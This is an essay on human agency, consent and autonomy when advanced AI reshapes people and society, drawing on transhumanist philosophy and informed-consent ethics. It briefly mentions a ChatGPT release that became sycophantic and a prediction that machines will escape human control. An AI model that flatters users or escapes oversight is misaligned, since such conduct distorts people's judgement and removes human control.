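# Human Agency and Consent When Advanced AI Transforms People and Their World

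## What it means to take part in being changed

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) may change people themselves as well as the tools they use. It could speed up the design of drugs and implants that alter memory, mood or concern for others. It could advise people so often and on so many subjects that their tastes and aims drift. It could also change the work, laws and institutions around them faster than they can follow. These changes raise questions of human agency and consent because people may undergo them without having a real part in them, and because it is unclear how much of a change someone must understand, choose or control to count as taking part.

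Much of the existing thinking comes from medicine, where doctors long assumed that they knew best. Informed consent became the dominant requirement only in the twentieth century, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, and the Nuremberg Code, a response to Nazi experiments, declared the voluntary consent of research subjects "absolutely essential". The requirement lets one person with no expertise refuse what any number of experts recommend. Plato would have disagreed with it, since he argued that people who want to be governed should go to whoever is able to govern, just as the sick go to a physician. Most people now reject both his medical ethics and his politics, but an AI that outdid every human doctor and official would strengthen the case for both.

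AI could transform people in three ways. The first is a change that a person is offered and accepts on a particular day, such as an operation, a drug or a device. The second is a gradual change in values through daily use of an AI system. The user makes thousands of small choices about what to read or whom to answer first, but none of them is a choice to become different. The third is a change in the world around people. Someone who refuses every implant and never talks to a chatbot will still look for work, raise children and obey laws in a society that AI has reshaped.

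In practice the routes mix. A worker who buys a memory implant because all her colleagues have one has chosen it, but she might not have bought one in a different office. More options do not always give people more control. The philosopher J. David Velleman made a related point about voluntary euthanasia, arguing that ruling it out can free patients from family pressure to choose it.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, calls the most famous problem in mathematics. Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of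 the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*), and one science journalist expected mathematicians to accept the proof before anyone understood it. Even experts can therefore have excellent grounds for relying on a result whose reasoning they cannot follow. Use of AI has grown along with its capability. On 29 September OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) put the company's weekly audience at 1.2 billion people and introduced AI agents that can "take on ongoing responsibilities". These developments show that a very large number of people now have an AI adviser at hand and that its best work can exceed human understanding, though they don't show that AI is changing what people value.

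### The terms

*Agency* is the capacity to form aims, decide on them and have those decisions make a difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* credits Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson with the standard view in philosophy, that a person acts when she does something that is intentional under some description. Suppose you turn on a light and so alert a burglar. You did both things, but only the first on purpose. A person who asks an AI adviser to pick a film every evening intends to get a film. If her taste narrows over some years, she may have helped to bring that about without intending to, much as you alerted the burglar.

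Agency also comes in degrees. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, treat it as a profile of seven capacities: representing the world and oneself, having goals, attaching expected values to the available actions, deciding, planning and monitoring one's own conduct, learning from the difference between expected and actual outcomes, and doing all this without outside control. A robotic vacuum cleaner has a little agency in this sense. They write mainly about machines, but the scheme suits people too, because it allows for changes that raise some capacities and lower others. An implant might improve its owner's planning and learning while giving the manufacturer some control over her.

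Philosophers disagree about when a person takes part in her own actions. Velleman argued that when someone disowns the motives that move her, being moved by them does not count as taking part. Alfred Mele replied that she does take part, but defectively. His distinction between defective participation and none is useful here because few of the changes AI might bring would leave a person with either full control or no control.

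*Autonomy* is governing one's life by values and reasons that are one's own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) distinguishes autonomy, which concerns whether a person's desires are independent and authentic, from freedom, which concerns whether she can act on them. Philosophers usually say autonomy requires competence, meaning that a person can reason and control herself, and authenticity, meaning that her desires are in some sense hers.

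It is hard to tell whether a changed person's values are authentically her own. Harry Frankfurt's influential test is whether, on reflection, she wants to be moved by the desires that move her. Critics reply that manipulation can distort her reflection as much as her desires. Some philosophers therefore propose a historical test, which asks how she came to be as she is. Someone who sincerely endorses values she acquired through a treatment, or through years of nudging, would pass Frankfurt's test but might fail a historical one. No test should be so strict that hardly anyone passes, because most adults count as autonomous in the basic sense despite the influences they already live under. Engineers often use "autonomy" in a less demanding sense. For Chai and Railton, it is the absence of outside control, so a driverless taxi can have a good deal of it.

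*Consent* is a person's authorisation of something that would otherwise wrong her. She agrees that another party may do a particular thing to her, under a particular description, so a patient who agrees to an operation on her knee has not agreed to one on her hip. Consent is valid only if the person is sufficiently competent, informed and free. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* states that a competent person who agrees voluntarily must also understand what she is authorising. How much she must understand is disputed.

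An *enhancement* is a change meant to raise a person's capacities above their present level, and a radical enhancement would raise them far above any level humans have reached. Ethicists mostly use the word more narrowly, for biomedical interventions that go beyond what restoring or sustaining health requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* (2015) points out that, in this narrower sense, no technology is an enhancement in itself. Surgery to strengthen an ankle is treatment for an injured cyclist but enhancement for a healthy one who wants to win races.

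*Superintelligence* means AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking. It would make questions about agency more pressing, because such a system might predict a person's decisions or carry them out before she has finished making them. *Human Agency in a Superintelligent World*, an online essay, argues that neither of these destroys agency by itself, but that rewriting the person's brain would, because the decisions that followed would no longer be hers.

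### How the terms come apart

These ideas are quite easy to separate, though in everyday talk people lump them together as being in control. Most of the examples that separate them come from medicine.

A person can consent and then have no further influence, as when she agrees to an irreversible procedure. Medical ethics limits this, at least in research, by allowing participants to withdraw at any point, however freely they signed up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on consent suggests this may be because nobody should be under another's arbitrary control, and a participant who could not leave would be under the investigator's control even if she had once waived her protection. If that is right, earlier consent does not settle everything that comes after it.

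People can also have a say in something without consenting to it. Under an opt-out system of organ donation, doctors may take organs from anyone who did not object while alive. Some writers call this presumed consent. Others call the phrase a fiction, since a person who never got round to objecting has not agreed to anything. She still had a say, because she could have objected. Similarly, residents of a city that introduces driverless buses can complain, campaign and change the rules for the buses, even if they never consented to them.

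Violating someone's consent does not always interfere with what they are doing. A surgeon who tries out an experimental procedure on an anaesthetised patient without her agreement does not interfere with any action of hers, because she is not performing any, but still grossly violates her consent. This case counts against explaining the whole subject in terms of agency, and it is relevant to changes that people undergo without noticing.

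A refusal can bind other people even when an equally confused agreement would authorise nothing. Suppose a competent patient turns down a safe and useful operation because he has misunderstood a simple medical fact, and there is no time to correct him. His decision is uninformed, so on many accounts it is not autonomous, but doctors still may not operate on him by force. This asymmetry could be important for fast and complicated changes, because people may be able to stop things that they do not understand well enough to approve.

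### Four cases

In the first example, a healthy woman of forty pays a clinic for a removable memory implant, designed largely by AI, that lets her recall names, documents and conversations far better than before. For her the implant is an enhancement, though for a patient with dementia it would be a treatment. She starts the change herself, and she can stop it if a surgeon will remove the device, the company stays in business long enough to support it, and years of relying on it have not weakened her own memory. She knows what the implant is for and the risks of the operation, but her understanding is partial. The engineers know more about the circuits, though probably not why every part of the AI's design works, and they have no special knowledge of how near-perfect recall will affect her marriage.

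Now suppose the change is permanent and alters what a person cares about. A man who thinks he is cold-hearted takes a single treatment that makes him care much more about strangers and much less about his career. Ethicists call this kind of intervention moral enhancement, and they worry about trade-offs, for instance that greater altruism might weaken people's ability to look after themselves. The man starts the change himself and can cancel it until the day of the treatment. Nobody can reverse it afterwards, so a right to withdraw at that point would be useless to him. His doctors can tell him how earlier patients behaved, but he cannot know beforehand what it is like to care in that way. Once he knows, he will judge the result by the values the treatment gave him.

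If a daily AI adviser changes someone, it does so gradually, not on a particular day as a medical treatment might. A twenty-year-old student begins by asking it about essays and train times, and later asks which job to take, which friends to keep up with and whether to have children. By thirty, her tastes and plans have changed a lot. Most people change between twenty and thirty, so no one can say how much of the difference is due to the adviser. It is also hard to say who started the change, because she chose to open the app and the company trained the system, but neither necessarily intended the outcome.

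She could stop on any evening, but she would first have to notice that something was happening, and no single evening gives her much reason to. A reader's reply to *Human Agency in a Superintelligent World* adds that people who defer to an AI may fail to develop or keep their own skills, and self-control may be one of those skills. The company, by contrast, can alter the adviser for everyone at once. Chai and Railton recall a release of ChatGPT that became sycophantic after a change apparently meant to make it more agreeable, and that users lost when OpenAI withdrew it. But even with ten years of the woman's conversations, the company may still have no idea how they changed her.

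The last case is a country that votes to let an AI govern it. Say that 58 per cent of voters approve, and the system then sets taxes, drafts laws and runs the ministries. This is a national version of what writers on AI call a handover, the deliberate grant to AI of lasting authority over decisions that shape humanity's future. The majority starts the change, but the other 42 per cent also have to live under it, as do children and everyone born later. Whether anyone can stop it depends partly on the terms of the vote, which might return all powers to parliament after five years or grant them permanently. Even a right of recall would be of little use if no official still knew how to run a ministry. Most voters would understand the question on the ballot paper but not much about how the system reaches its decisions, and if it were a superintelligence, perhaps no human would understand that.

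Philosophers disagree about whether a person who freely decides to live under someone else's command is still autonomous. Some hold that she is not, however voluntary the decision was. Others object that this view counts people as autonomous only if they live in ways the theorist approves of. A country that makes the same choice has an extra difficulty, because it also chooses for the people who voted no.

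## The transhumanist case for choosing one's own transformation

Transhumanists think people should be free to use technology to move beyond present human limits, and often think they should do so. *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (Bostrom, 2005) describes them as wanting enhancement to be widely available, with each individual having broad discretion over what to use. The philosopher Max More set out the modern view under the name "transhumanism" in a 1990 essay. In *The Philosophy of Transhumanism*, he treats human nature as one point on an evolutionary path, neither perfect nor entitled to our allegiance. If he is right, a woman who wants to stop ageing or losing her temper doesn't have to justify that wish, and anyone who wants her to keep these traits needs a better reason than that they are natural.

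More also thinks that people should use this freedom. *Principles of Extropy* (More, 2003) recommends continual physical, intellectual and emotional self-improvement, including changes to the brain. "Extropy" is his word for a system's intelligence, order, vitality and drive to improve. He expects people to decide for themselves whether to change or stay the same, weigh the risks and take responsibility for the result. He also expects them to put little weight on claims that nobody can check, and not to hand their judgement over to a church, a party or a partner. More warns against waiting for superior forces, such as God, the State or extraterrestrials, to give us progress.

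### A right to change and a right not to

Someone who met More's standard might still live under a government that forbids her to change. Anders Sandberg, who studies the ethics of enhancement, argues that such a ban would violate what he calls *morphological freedom*, the right to modify one's body as one wishes or to leave it alone. In *Morphological Freedom*, which began as a talk in 2001, Sandberg (2013) derives this right from more familiar ones. People have a right to live and to seek happiness. Because they disagree about what makes them happy, they need freedom to act on their own ideas of it. That freedom is worth little if others control their bodies, so they also need a right to their own bodies. If someone's happiness requires a bodily change, whether dyed hair or a change of sex, her freedom and her right to her body together entitle her to make it. Sandberg extends this right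 to changes to the brain, because he sees no line between body and mind.

The right to transform oneself is a negative one. Others may not force a change or prevent one, such as a man turning his skin green, but they don't have to help.

A critic could accept every step but the last, since a right to control something does not always include a right to alter it in any way. Homeowners, for example, still need planning permission. Sandberg also has an argument that doesn't depend on the derivation. He imagines treatments that restore function to many disabled people, and a health official who notices how much money cures would save. Some disabled people want a cure, but others have built their self-image around the bodies they have and would take the offer as an attack on their dignity. A ban on forced treatment would not stop the official from publicly calling those who refuse irresponsible,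 so they also need a recognised right to be different. Sandberg expects this protection to last longer if the same right lets other people make the changes they want.

He limits his argument to informed, consenting adults and treats deliberate changes to the brain's motivational systems as a special case. His basic case therefore covers the woman who buys a memory implant but not the man who takes a treatment to care more about strangers. In a later chapter, *Morphological freedom and the limits to transforming the body*, Sandberg adds that the limits of the right depend on what justifies it. A right based on autonomy doesn't cover changes that undermine autonomy, and one based on people's interests will hardly ever cover a permanent loss of intelligence, even if someone wants it. He also points out that a duty for humanity to become posthuman would fit badly with a right to stay the same,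 because anyone who hesitated would be failing the species.

Dale Carrico, a critic whom Sandberg discusses, objects that consent requires more than the absence of force. He thinks people also need things like trustworthy information, a guaranteed income and healthcare to choose without duress. Sandberg answers that this is largely the familiar dispute between liberals and social democrats about how to share resources. That may be true of income, but it is less convincing about information, because Sandberg's argument covers only informed people.

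### Why becoming posthuman might be good

Bostrom (2008), in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, tries to give people a reason to change themselves, which a right to change does not provide. He defines a posthuman as a being with at least one general capacity far above anything a current human can reach without new technology. The general capacities are staying healthy and active, thinking (which includes appreciating music and jokes), and enjoying life and responding to it with fitting emotions. He argues that some posthuman lives would be very good, and that it could be good for most people alive today to become posthuman in some way. He leaves aside feasibility, cost, risk and the effects on society.

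Much of his evidence is about what people already want. They spend heavily on health and education, and those best placed to judge usually want more. Old people in fair health overwhelmingly choose to go on living. He thinks gifted musicians are keener than others to improve, though he admits this is only his impression. He finds it implausible that gains would stop being worth having just where the human range happens to end.

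Bostrom also imagines a tribe that has always lived in a deep, narrow valley. A sage who has climbed the ridge describes plains, lakes and the sea, and suggests that so much land probably holds great riches. Likewise, there are far more possible posthuman lives than human ones, so it would be surprising if the human ones included all the best. This is a fair reason to explore but a weaker reason to move, since a large territory also has plenty of bad places. Some changes to a person would also be permanent, while the tribe could walk home if it disliked the plains.

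A life can be very good without being good for you, if you would have to become somebody else to live it. Bostrom thinks a person most clearly survives the change when seven conditions hold:

- The change adds or strengthens capacities without sacrificing old ones.
- It happens gradually, over an extended period.
- The person freely and competently chooses each step.
- She can still use her old capacities from time to time.
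- She keeps her memories and many of her basic desires.
- She keeps many of her relationships.
- The change fits her life story and her idea of herself.

He doesn't insist on all seven, because nobody holds emigration or religious conversion to that standard. His main comparison is with growing up. An adult has vastly greater mental powers than she had as an infant, though she has lost a few abilities, such as learning a language without an accent. Yet nobody thinks it is bad for a child to grow up.

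The comparison supports his claim that a radical change can benefit the person who goes through it. It doesn't help with consent, because no infant chooses to become an adult. Parents and teachers direct much of the process, and we accept this partly because children cannot yet direct it themselves. Adults can, so the benefit to them is not enough to justify imposing a transformation on them.

### When an AI designs the change

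More, Sandberg and Bostrom picture a person who directs her own transformation. Todd Huffman, one of Sandberg's examples, comes close to this. He implanted a magnet in a fingertip to feel magnetic fields, after carefully working out how to minimise the risk. He expected to sense static magnets, but was more sensitive to motors and live cables. Sandberg thinks such surprises are normal, since people often have to try a modification to find out what it is good for. Although Huffman couldn't foresee the experience, a magnet is simple enough for its owner to understand.

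Suppose an AI develops a drug that greatly improves concentration. Trials show fairly precisely what it does to people, but no human can understand why it works. A woman who takes it knows more about the outcome than Huffman did, but much less about the means. The right Sandberg defends still protects her from interference, provided she counts as informed.

It is harder to say whether she meets More's standard. She decides whether to take the drug, but she can't check the reasoning behind it, and it is quite like a gift from a superior force. She can keep some independence by relying on the trial results rather than the AI's assurances, much as patients do with drugs whose mechanism is unclear. This works less well if the AI also runs the trials, or if it persuaded her to want better concentration.

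A capable AI might satisfy most of Bostrom's conditions better than human designers could. It could spread the change over years and leave her memories and friendships intact. The condition about choice is harder to meet, because if the AI picks every option and describes every alternative, she could freely accept fifty steps in a row without ever having decided where they lead. She would also be unable to check what the AI tells her, just as none of the villagers in Bostrom's valley can climb the ridge to check what the sage tells them.

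### Merging with AI to keep up with it

Some transhumanists want to change because they think it will soon be dangerous not to. *Transforming Ourselves*, a 1990s post to a mailing list of More's fellow extropians, predicts that intelligent machines will build still more intelligent ones and escape human control. It argues that restraining the machines may work for a while, but that the only real solution is to integrate them into our own bodies and minds. More also expected people to merge with their technology, but he described this as a way of extending their freedom. The neuroscientist Christof Koch has more recently suggested brain implants as a way to keep up with machines, as Horgan notes in *Who Wants to Be a Cyborg?*, an interview with the philosopher Susan Schneider from early in the Covid pandemic.

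Schneider calls herself a transhumanist, but she worries that people will feel pressured to get implants to stay competitive at work or college. She also fears that, without legal safeguards, companies could sell their users' thoughts to the highest bidder. She says enhancement should be truly optional. That is hard to reconcile with the argument for merging with AI. If people must merge to stay safe or employable, they may keep a legal right to refuse, but they could lose their livelihoods by using it.

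It is also unclear whether the person or the implant would be keeping up with AI. If the implant does most of the reasoning, the person may get better answers without understanding them any better than someone who reads them off a screen. Implants would also need to arrive soon and then improve as fast as AI does.

Elon Musk, who co-founded the implant company Neuralink, posted on X on 5 October 2026 that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer's main system and then has nothing left to do. Émile Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, reports that many people took Musk to mean that AI should replace our species. The post doesn't mention merging with AI. Someone who agrees with it on that reading has given up the hope that made merging attractive, which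 was that humans would still take part.

### Agar's objection

The philosopher Nicholas Agar accepts moderate enhancement, up to about the best that humans can now achieve. In *Humanity's End* (2010), he argues against going far beyond that level, which he illustrates with Albert Einstein's intellect, Usain Bolt's speed and Jeanne Calment's 122-year life. He bases the argument on what he calls species-relativism. According to Blackford (2021) in *Destiny and Desire*, Agar defines this as the view that members of one species may properly value experiences and ways of existing that lack value for members of another. Posthuman goods might therefore be real goods for posthumans and still give us no reason to become posthuman. The change could also make us lose things that we value as humans.

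Dogs have a far better sense of smell than we do, but nobody thinks we should adopt their values because of it, so Agar doesn't see why we should adopt posthumans' values because of their superior intellect. In IEET's *Hughes, Bostrom Respond to Agar in Hastings Center Report*, Bostrom agrees that something isn't valuable merely because a posthuman would value it, since posthumans can be wrong too. But he argues that even if value depends on what humans are disposed to value, there could be goods for us that we can only reach, or fully grasp, as posthumans. This answers Agar in principle but doesn't much help someone deciding whether to become posthuman. Before the change, she can't tell goods she was always disposed to value from things she will like only because the change altered her, a problem L. A. Paul discusses as transformative experience.

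Russell Blackford, also a philosopher, doubts that species-relative values give Agar's argument much support. Apart from a few basics, such as love of one's children and the survival of one's society, people disagree about what is valuable, even within one country. If people everywhere resent growing frail, that shared value is a reason to exceed human limits, and human values need not include a wish to remain human. Agar also predicts that people who no longer aged would become extremely afraid of death, but Blackford regards this as speculation.

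Blackford takes one part of Agar's case more seriously. People often make choices that will change their values, such as having children or training as doctors, but they have watched other parents and doctors first. Blackford calls the choice of radical enhancement "doubly unknown" because it would transform the chooser in a way that no one has yet observed. He therefore wants people to try moderate enhancement first and move towards radical enhancement gradually, with repeated chances to take stock and reconsider. He also worries that humans and posthumans might lose their spontaneous empathy for each other, which could lead to civil strife.

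James Hughes is one of the four transhumanists whom Agar's book attacks. In *Agar Was Right, Just Not About Posthumans*, Hughes (2026) still rejects Agar's objection to human enhancement, but accepts much of it as an objection to superintelligence. Agar warned that beings with incomprehensible abilities would threaten our autonomy even if they meant well, because we would still live under their rule. Hughes thinks this describes what the AI companies are building. In his view, superintelligent machines are arriving all at once, serve profit and are opaque even to their makers. He wants democratic states to assess them cautiously and extend their legal status only as they earn trust.

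Human enhancement seems much more continuous to him. Eyeglasses, vaccines and cochlear implants changed what bodies can do without creating a new species with interests of its own. A woman who gets a neural prosthesis for dementia and then a gene therapy against ageing is still someone's daughter, and she still votes, pays taxes and grieves. People like her are enhanced one at a time, through medical systems that democracies can regulate, fund and share out fairly.

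### Whether gradual change is enough

Hughes relies on gradual change for several things, including a person's survival, which it does not guarantee. Schneider imagines a shop in 2040 that sells a bundle called Merge, which moves all of a customer's mental functions to the cloud over five years. More thinks a mind might persist through a gradual replacement of its neurons if the new parts do the same job. Schneider points out that if the self depends on a working biological brain, the customer will at some point have killed herself. The two disagree about what a person is, and a slower schedule would not settle that. Schneider herself would stick to slow, biological enhancements, but if a person cannot survive without her biological brain, replacing it slowly is no safer than replacing it quickly.

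Hughes also expects gradual enhancement to keep people tied to one another, but his examples, such as eyeglasses and vaccines, don't take anyone far beyond the human range. Sandberg's later chapter makes the same point about current and foreseeable enhancements in general. Such enhancements therefore tell us little about what would happen after a hundred further steps. Hughes's essay also contains a less reassuring example. He calls billionaires the hostile posthumans of today and says they already see their interests as separate from ours. He describes their powers as radically discontinuous, but they too have parents, and most of them grew rich in countries that could have taxed them more.

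The best argument for small steps is that they can give people time to look at the results and stop. This argument is weaker when the steps change what someone cares about. Suppose each of twenty treatments makes a man care 5 per cent less about his old friends. He hardly notices any single loss, and at each review he judges the next treatment by the values the last one left him with. By the end, his concern for his friends has fallen to about 36 per cent of what it was (0.95²⁰), a result he might have refused at the start. The student with the AI adviser has the same difficulty, and the slowness of her change helps to hide it. Blackford's stocktakes would help here only if someone recorded the starting point, compared the person with it and could still stop or reverse the process.

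Hughes's distinction between enhanced humans and superintelligent machines also becomes less clear if the machines design the enhancements. Regulators would then approve treatments that might be as opaque as the systems he wants them to keep out. A slow pace also does not suit people who want to merge with AI to keep up with it. If a country tested each step for ten years, its citizens would have a better chance to choose but would fall behind the machines. Hughes is most convincing about changes that human doctors can assess and patients can reverse, and the memory implant might well be one of these.

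### What people say they would change

Riis, Simmons and Goodwin (2008) surveyed students about which of their traits they would be willing to enhance. Sandberg reports in a later chapter that between 35 and 54 per cent would enhance traits such as reflexes, rote memory, wakefulness, or ability in languages or mathematics, but only 13 per cent would enhance their empathy and 9 per cent their kindness. He concludes that the students wanted to be who they already were, but better at it. This fits Bostrom's condition that people keep their basic desires. It also gives some support to Agar's idea that people value what they are, although the students seem to have been protecting their own characters more than their species. The respondents were students answering hypothetical questions about themselves, so the figures don't show what older people would do, or what anyone would do once colleagues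 had begun to enhance.

Whether people say they want longer lives depends a good deal on how the question is worded. Bostrom cites a survey by Cohen and Langer (2005) in which 27 per cent of respondents said they would like to live to 100 or older. When respondents were later asked whether reaching 100 would be worth it if they had to exercise, avoid alcohol and stress, and watch their diet, 64 per cent said yes, although these conditions made the offer worse. Bostrom suspects that the second question sounded more like a real choice and the first more like a mind game. If so, surveys may understate how many people would accept an enhancement if it were actually offered.

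Other people's guesses about what a patient wants are a poor substitute for asking. In a study of 414 hospital patients aged 80 to 98, also cited by Bostrom, 40.8 per cent would not give up any time in exchange for excellent health. The people who would have decided on the patients' behalf expected them to give up significantly more time than they would have.

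## How much a person must understand in order to consent

When doctors cannot rely on relatives' guesses about what a patient wants, they have to ask her, and her consent is valid only if she understood enough of the question. Medical ethicists have argued for decades about how much is enough. They mostly discuss drugs, operations and clinical trials, which are simpler than an AI-designed memory implant, but the implant raises the same disagreements.

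### The parts of consent

It helps to divide informed consent into competence, disclosure, understanding, voluntariness and authorisation, because any one of these can fail while the others hold.

A healthy woman of forty who wants a memory implant is competent to consent if she can follow what the surgeon tells her, apply it to her own life, weigh it and decide. Competence varies with the decision, so a man with early dementia might be able to choose where to live but not whether to have brain surgery. The clinic is responsible for disclosing information, and the woman's understanding is how much of it she takes in. Her decision is voluntary if nobody controls it in a way they have no right to.

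Authorisation is the act of giving permission. Encyclopedia.com's *Informed Consent: Meaning and Elements* lists it separately from deciding in favour of a plan. A woman might decide on Sunday to have surgery, but her surgeon has no permission until she tells him on Monday. People can also sign a form without having decided anything, as many do when they click "Agree" on a website.

### Three accounts of how much is enough

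In *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986), Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp describe informed consent as autonomous authorisation. A patient gives it when she intentionally authorises a professional to do something, with substantial understanding and without other people substantially controlling her. She doesn't need to know everything, but she must understand the facts that would matter to her decision. A violinist considering hand surgery may need to understand a small risk of stiffness that most patients would ignore.

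In *Informed Consent: What Must Be Disclosed and What Must Be Understood?*, Joseph Millum and Danielle Bromwich (2021) reject what they call the standard view, that a patient's consent is valid only if she understands everything the doctor has to disclose. A doctor who assumes this works out what to disclose by asking what the patient needs to understand. Millum and Bromwich find the standard view in the Nuremberg Code, the Declaration of Helsinki and most of the scholarly literature.

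Millum and Bromwich's main argument uses two cases. A researcher is testing a drug that has risks A, B, C and D. In the first case, she knows only about A and B. She tells a volunteer about both, adds that there may be unknown risks, and he agrees. In the second case, she also knows about C but tells him exactly the same things. His consent seems valid in the first case and invalid in the second, where she hid C. Yet he understands the same facts in both, so a gap in his understanding can't explain the difference. They conclude that the researcher in the second case invalidated his consent by controlling which facts he could consider.

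They therefore see disclosure as a safeguard against that kind of control. Someone asking for consent must disclose a fact if she knows it, has reason to think it relevant to the decision, and judges that the other person would reasonably expect to hear it. Kind motives don't excuse withholding it. Bromwich and Millum (2013) discuss the Jewish Chronic Disease Hospital case, in which doctors in Brooklyn injected elderly patients with live cancer cells without telling them what the cells were. A researcher who explains the risks in English to someone she knows speaks only Spanish also controls his decision, just as if she had said nothing, because he can't understand her.

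Millum and Bromwich argue that consent requires much less understanding. A person must understand that someone is asking for her consent, how to give or refuse it, and what she would be permitting. If a physician asks to draw blood and the patient thinks the question is about traffic, his "yes" does not give permission. But he can consent to a blood test without knowing its risks or purpose, just as you can lend a friend your car for an hour without asking why.

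In *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics* (2007), Neil Manson and Onora O'Neill start from the purpose of consent. A surgeon normally may not cut you open. When you consent, you waive your claim not to be cut, but only for one surgeon and one operation. You must know what you are waiving, and what the surgeon tells you must be intelligible, accurate and open to checking. Manson and O'Neill worry less about how many facts the patient takes in than about whether the two people communicated properly. Millum and Bromwich also treat consent as changing what one party may do to another, so these two accounts are closer to each other than either is to Faden and Beauchamp's.

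### A ladder of understanding

The table sorts what someone might know about a change into four rungs, from the least demanding to the most.

| Rung | What the woman would know about her implant | Who requires it |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | A surgeon will put a device in her brain to change how she remembers, and she may refuse | All three accounts |
| Effects | How much her recall should improve, and the chance of bleeding, infection or a failed device | Faden and Beauchamp; Manson and O'Neill where it bears on what she waives |
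| Mechanism | How the device stores and retrieves memories | Faden and Beauchamp, but only if it would matter to her decision |
| Experience | What it is like to live with near-perfect recall | None as a general rule |

On Faden and Beauchamp's account, different people could need different levels of understanding to consent. A woman who would refuse any device that sends recordings to its maker needs to know something about how the device works, while a neighbour who doesn't care about this may not. The account has more trouble when a person needs to know what living with the device would be like. The effect of near-perfect recall on her marriage might matter to the woman more than anything else, but no surgeon can tell her what it would be. This raises the question of whether she can consent without knowing it.

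Understanding what one is permitting demands more than it seems to. Millum and Bromwich point out that a patient who agrees to a blood test has agreed to a thin needle and a small sample, and a nurse who took two pints could not defend herself by saying that he had agreed. Patient and nurse both know what a blood test normally involves, but nobody yet knows this about an AI memory implant. A patient who agrees to an implant might or might not be permitting monthly software updates that change which memories come to mind first, or a copy of her recollections on the company's servers. The clinic would have to spell these things out, because she and the surgeon have no shared custom to rely on.

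Enhancement also makes it harder to separate an act from its effects. Millum and Bromwich can say that someone agrees to a blood test without knowing its purpose, because taking blood is separate from the reason for taking it. But if the woman agrees to a device in her brain without realising that it will alter her memory, she has permitted the surgery, and it is hard to see how she has permitted the alteration. Likewise, a man who takes a treatment to care more about strangers doesn't know what he is authorising unless he knows that it will change what he cares about. I think even the least demanding account of consent must therefore require people to know the main intended effect of an enhancement, though perhaps not its side effects.

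Millum and Bromwich describe a patient, Billy, who is quite like the woman with the implant. He is joining an early trial of a brain-stimulating implant for drug-resistant epilepsy. The doctor explains everything, but Billy stares out of the window, barely skims the form and asks no questions. He knows that surgeons will open his skull and implant something, so his consent may well be valid. Millum and Bromwich still think it could be wrong to enrol him, because doctors also have a duty to help people decide well. That duty becomes stricter as the stakes rise, and in a case like Billy's, doctors may need to test what the patient has understood.

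The woman with the implant has no illness to relieve, so the clinic has at least as much reason to test her understanding as it would a sick patient's. The clinic earns money only if she says yes, so someone with no stake in the sale should probably run the test.

AI creates a further problem for Millum and Bromwich's rule on disclosure, because the rule covers only what the person asking for consent knows. They accept that a researcher who doesn't know about a published risk hasn't invalidated anyone's consent, although she has failed in her professional duty to keep up with her field. Suppose an AI designed the implant, and the implant's test data contain signs of a side effect that no employee has noticed. The surgeon doesn't know about the side effect, so the rule doesn't require her to disclose it. A company could even benefit from never asking its AI about side effects. The professional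 duty to keep up with the field would have to extend to asking the AI about them.

### What people understand when they consent now

*Participants' understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades* (Tam, Huy and colleagues, 2015) combined 103 studies of people who had joined clinical trials or agreed to let a child take part. These are its pooled estimates, with the nearest rung of the ladder added.

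| What participants understood | Share | Nearest rung |
|---|---|---|
| They could withdraw at any time | 75.8% | Permission |
| They were taking part in research | 74.7% | Permission |
| Taking part was voluntary | 74.7% | Permission |
| Potential benefits | 74.0% | Effects |
| Purpose of the study | 69.6% | Effects |
| Potential risks and side effects | 67.0% | Effects |
| Confidentiality | 66.2% | Permission |
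| Alternative treatment was available if they withdrew | 64.1% | Permission |
| The study was comparing treatments | 62.9% | Mechanism |
| Placebo | 53.3% | Mechanism |
| Randomisation | 52.1% | Mechanism |

Only 54.9 per cent could name at least one risk, and understanding had not improved over 30 years. *The reality of informed consent* (Pietrzykowski and Smilowska, 2021) reviewed the evidence again and also found that patients' comprehension was limited.

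These averages are rough. The studies had between 8 and 1,789 participants, and their results varied a lot. Some researchers questioned people immediately after they had agreed, and others waited months or years, so they partly measured forgetting. The averages also don't show how many people understood everything on the list.

Millum and Bromwich cite a study of American cancer patients in which 29 per cent wrongly agreed that the treatment on trial had already been proven the best for their cancer, and another 40 per cent were unsure. The mistake is serious because someone who believes the treatment is proven will see little reason to refuse it.

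People living in hardship can understand much less about the research they take part in. *Compliance with research ethics in epidemiological studies targeted to conflict-affected areas* reports on people in western Ethiopia who had taken part in a malnutrition survey. Only 26.3 per cent understood that the survey was research, and only 27 per cent understood that they could withdraw, but 75 per cent correctly identified the benefits.

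People may also feel that they understand when they don't. In *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows*, Ma, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) asked 293 parents to imagine that their child wanted to use a learning app. The parents saw the app's privacy policy, answered six questions about it and decided whether to consent. In the three groups where parents could consent whatever their score, 32 of the 142 parents got at least five answers right. Of those 32, 96.9 per cent consented, as did 97.3 per cent of the rest. Across the whole experiment, 85.4 per cent of parents said they understood the terms.

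Understanding the policy made almost no difference to what parents chose. Perhaps the terms were acceptable, so those who understood them had no reason to refuse. The decision was also hypothetical, and people might read more carefully before brain surgery. But the result shows that we can infer very little about how many people understood from a high rate of agreement.

### Whether the standard is too high

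Dougherty (2020) sets out a dilemma in *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding*. If patients must understand what doctors disclose, malpractice is widespread. If no practical reform would get them to understand it, requiring understanding would also stop valuable treatment and research.

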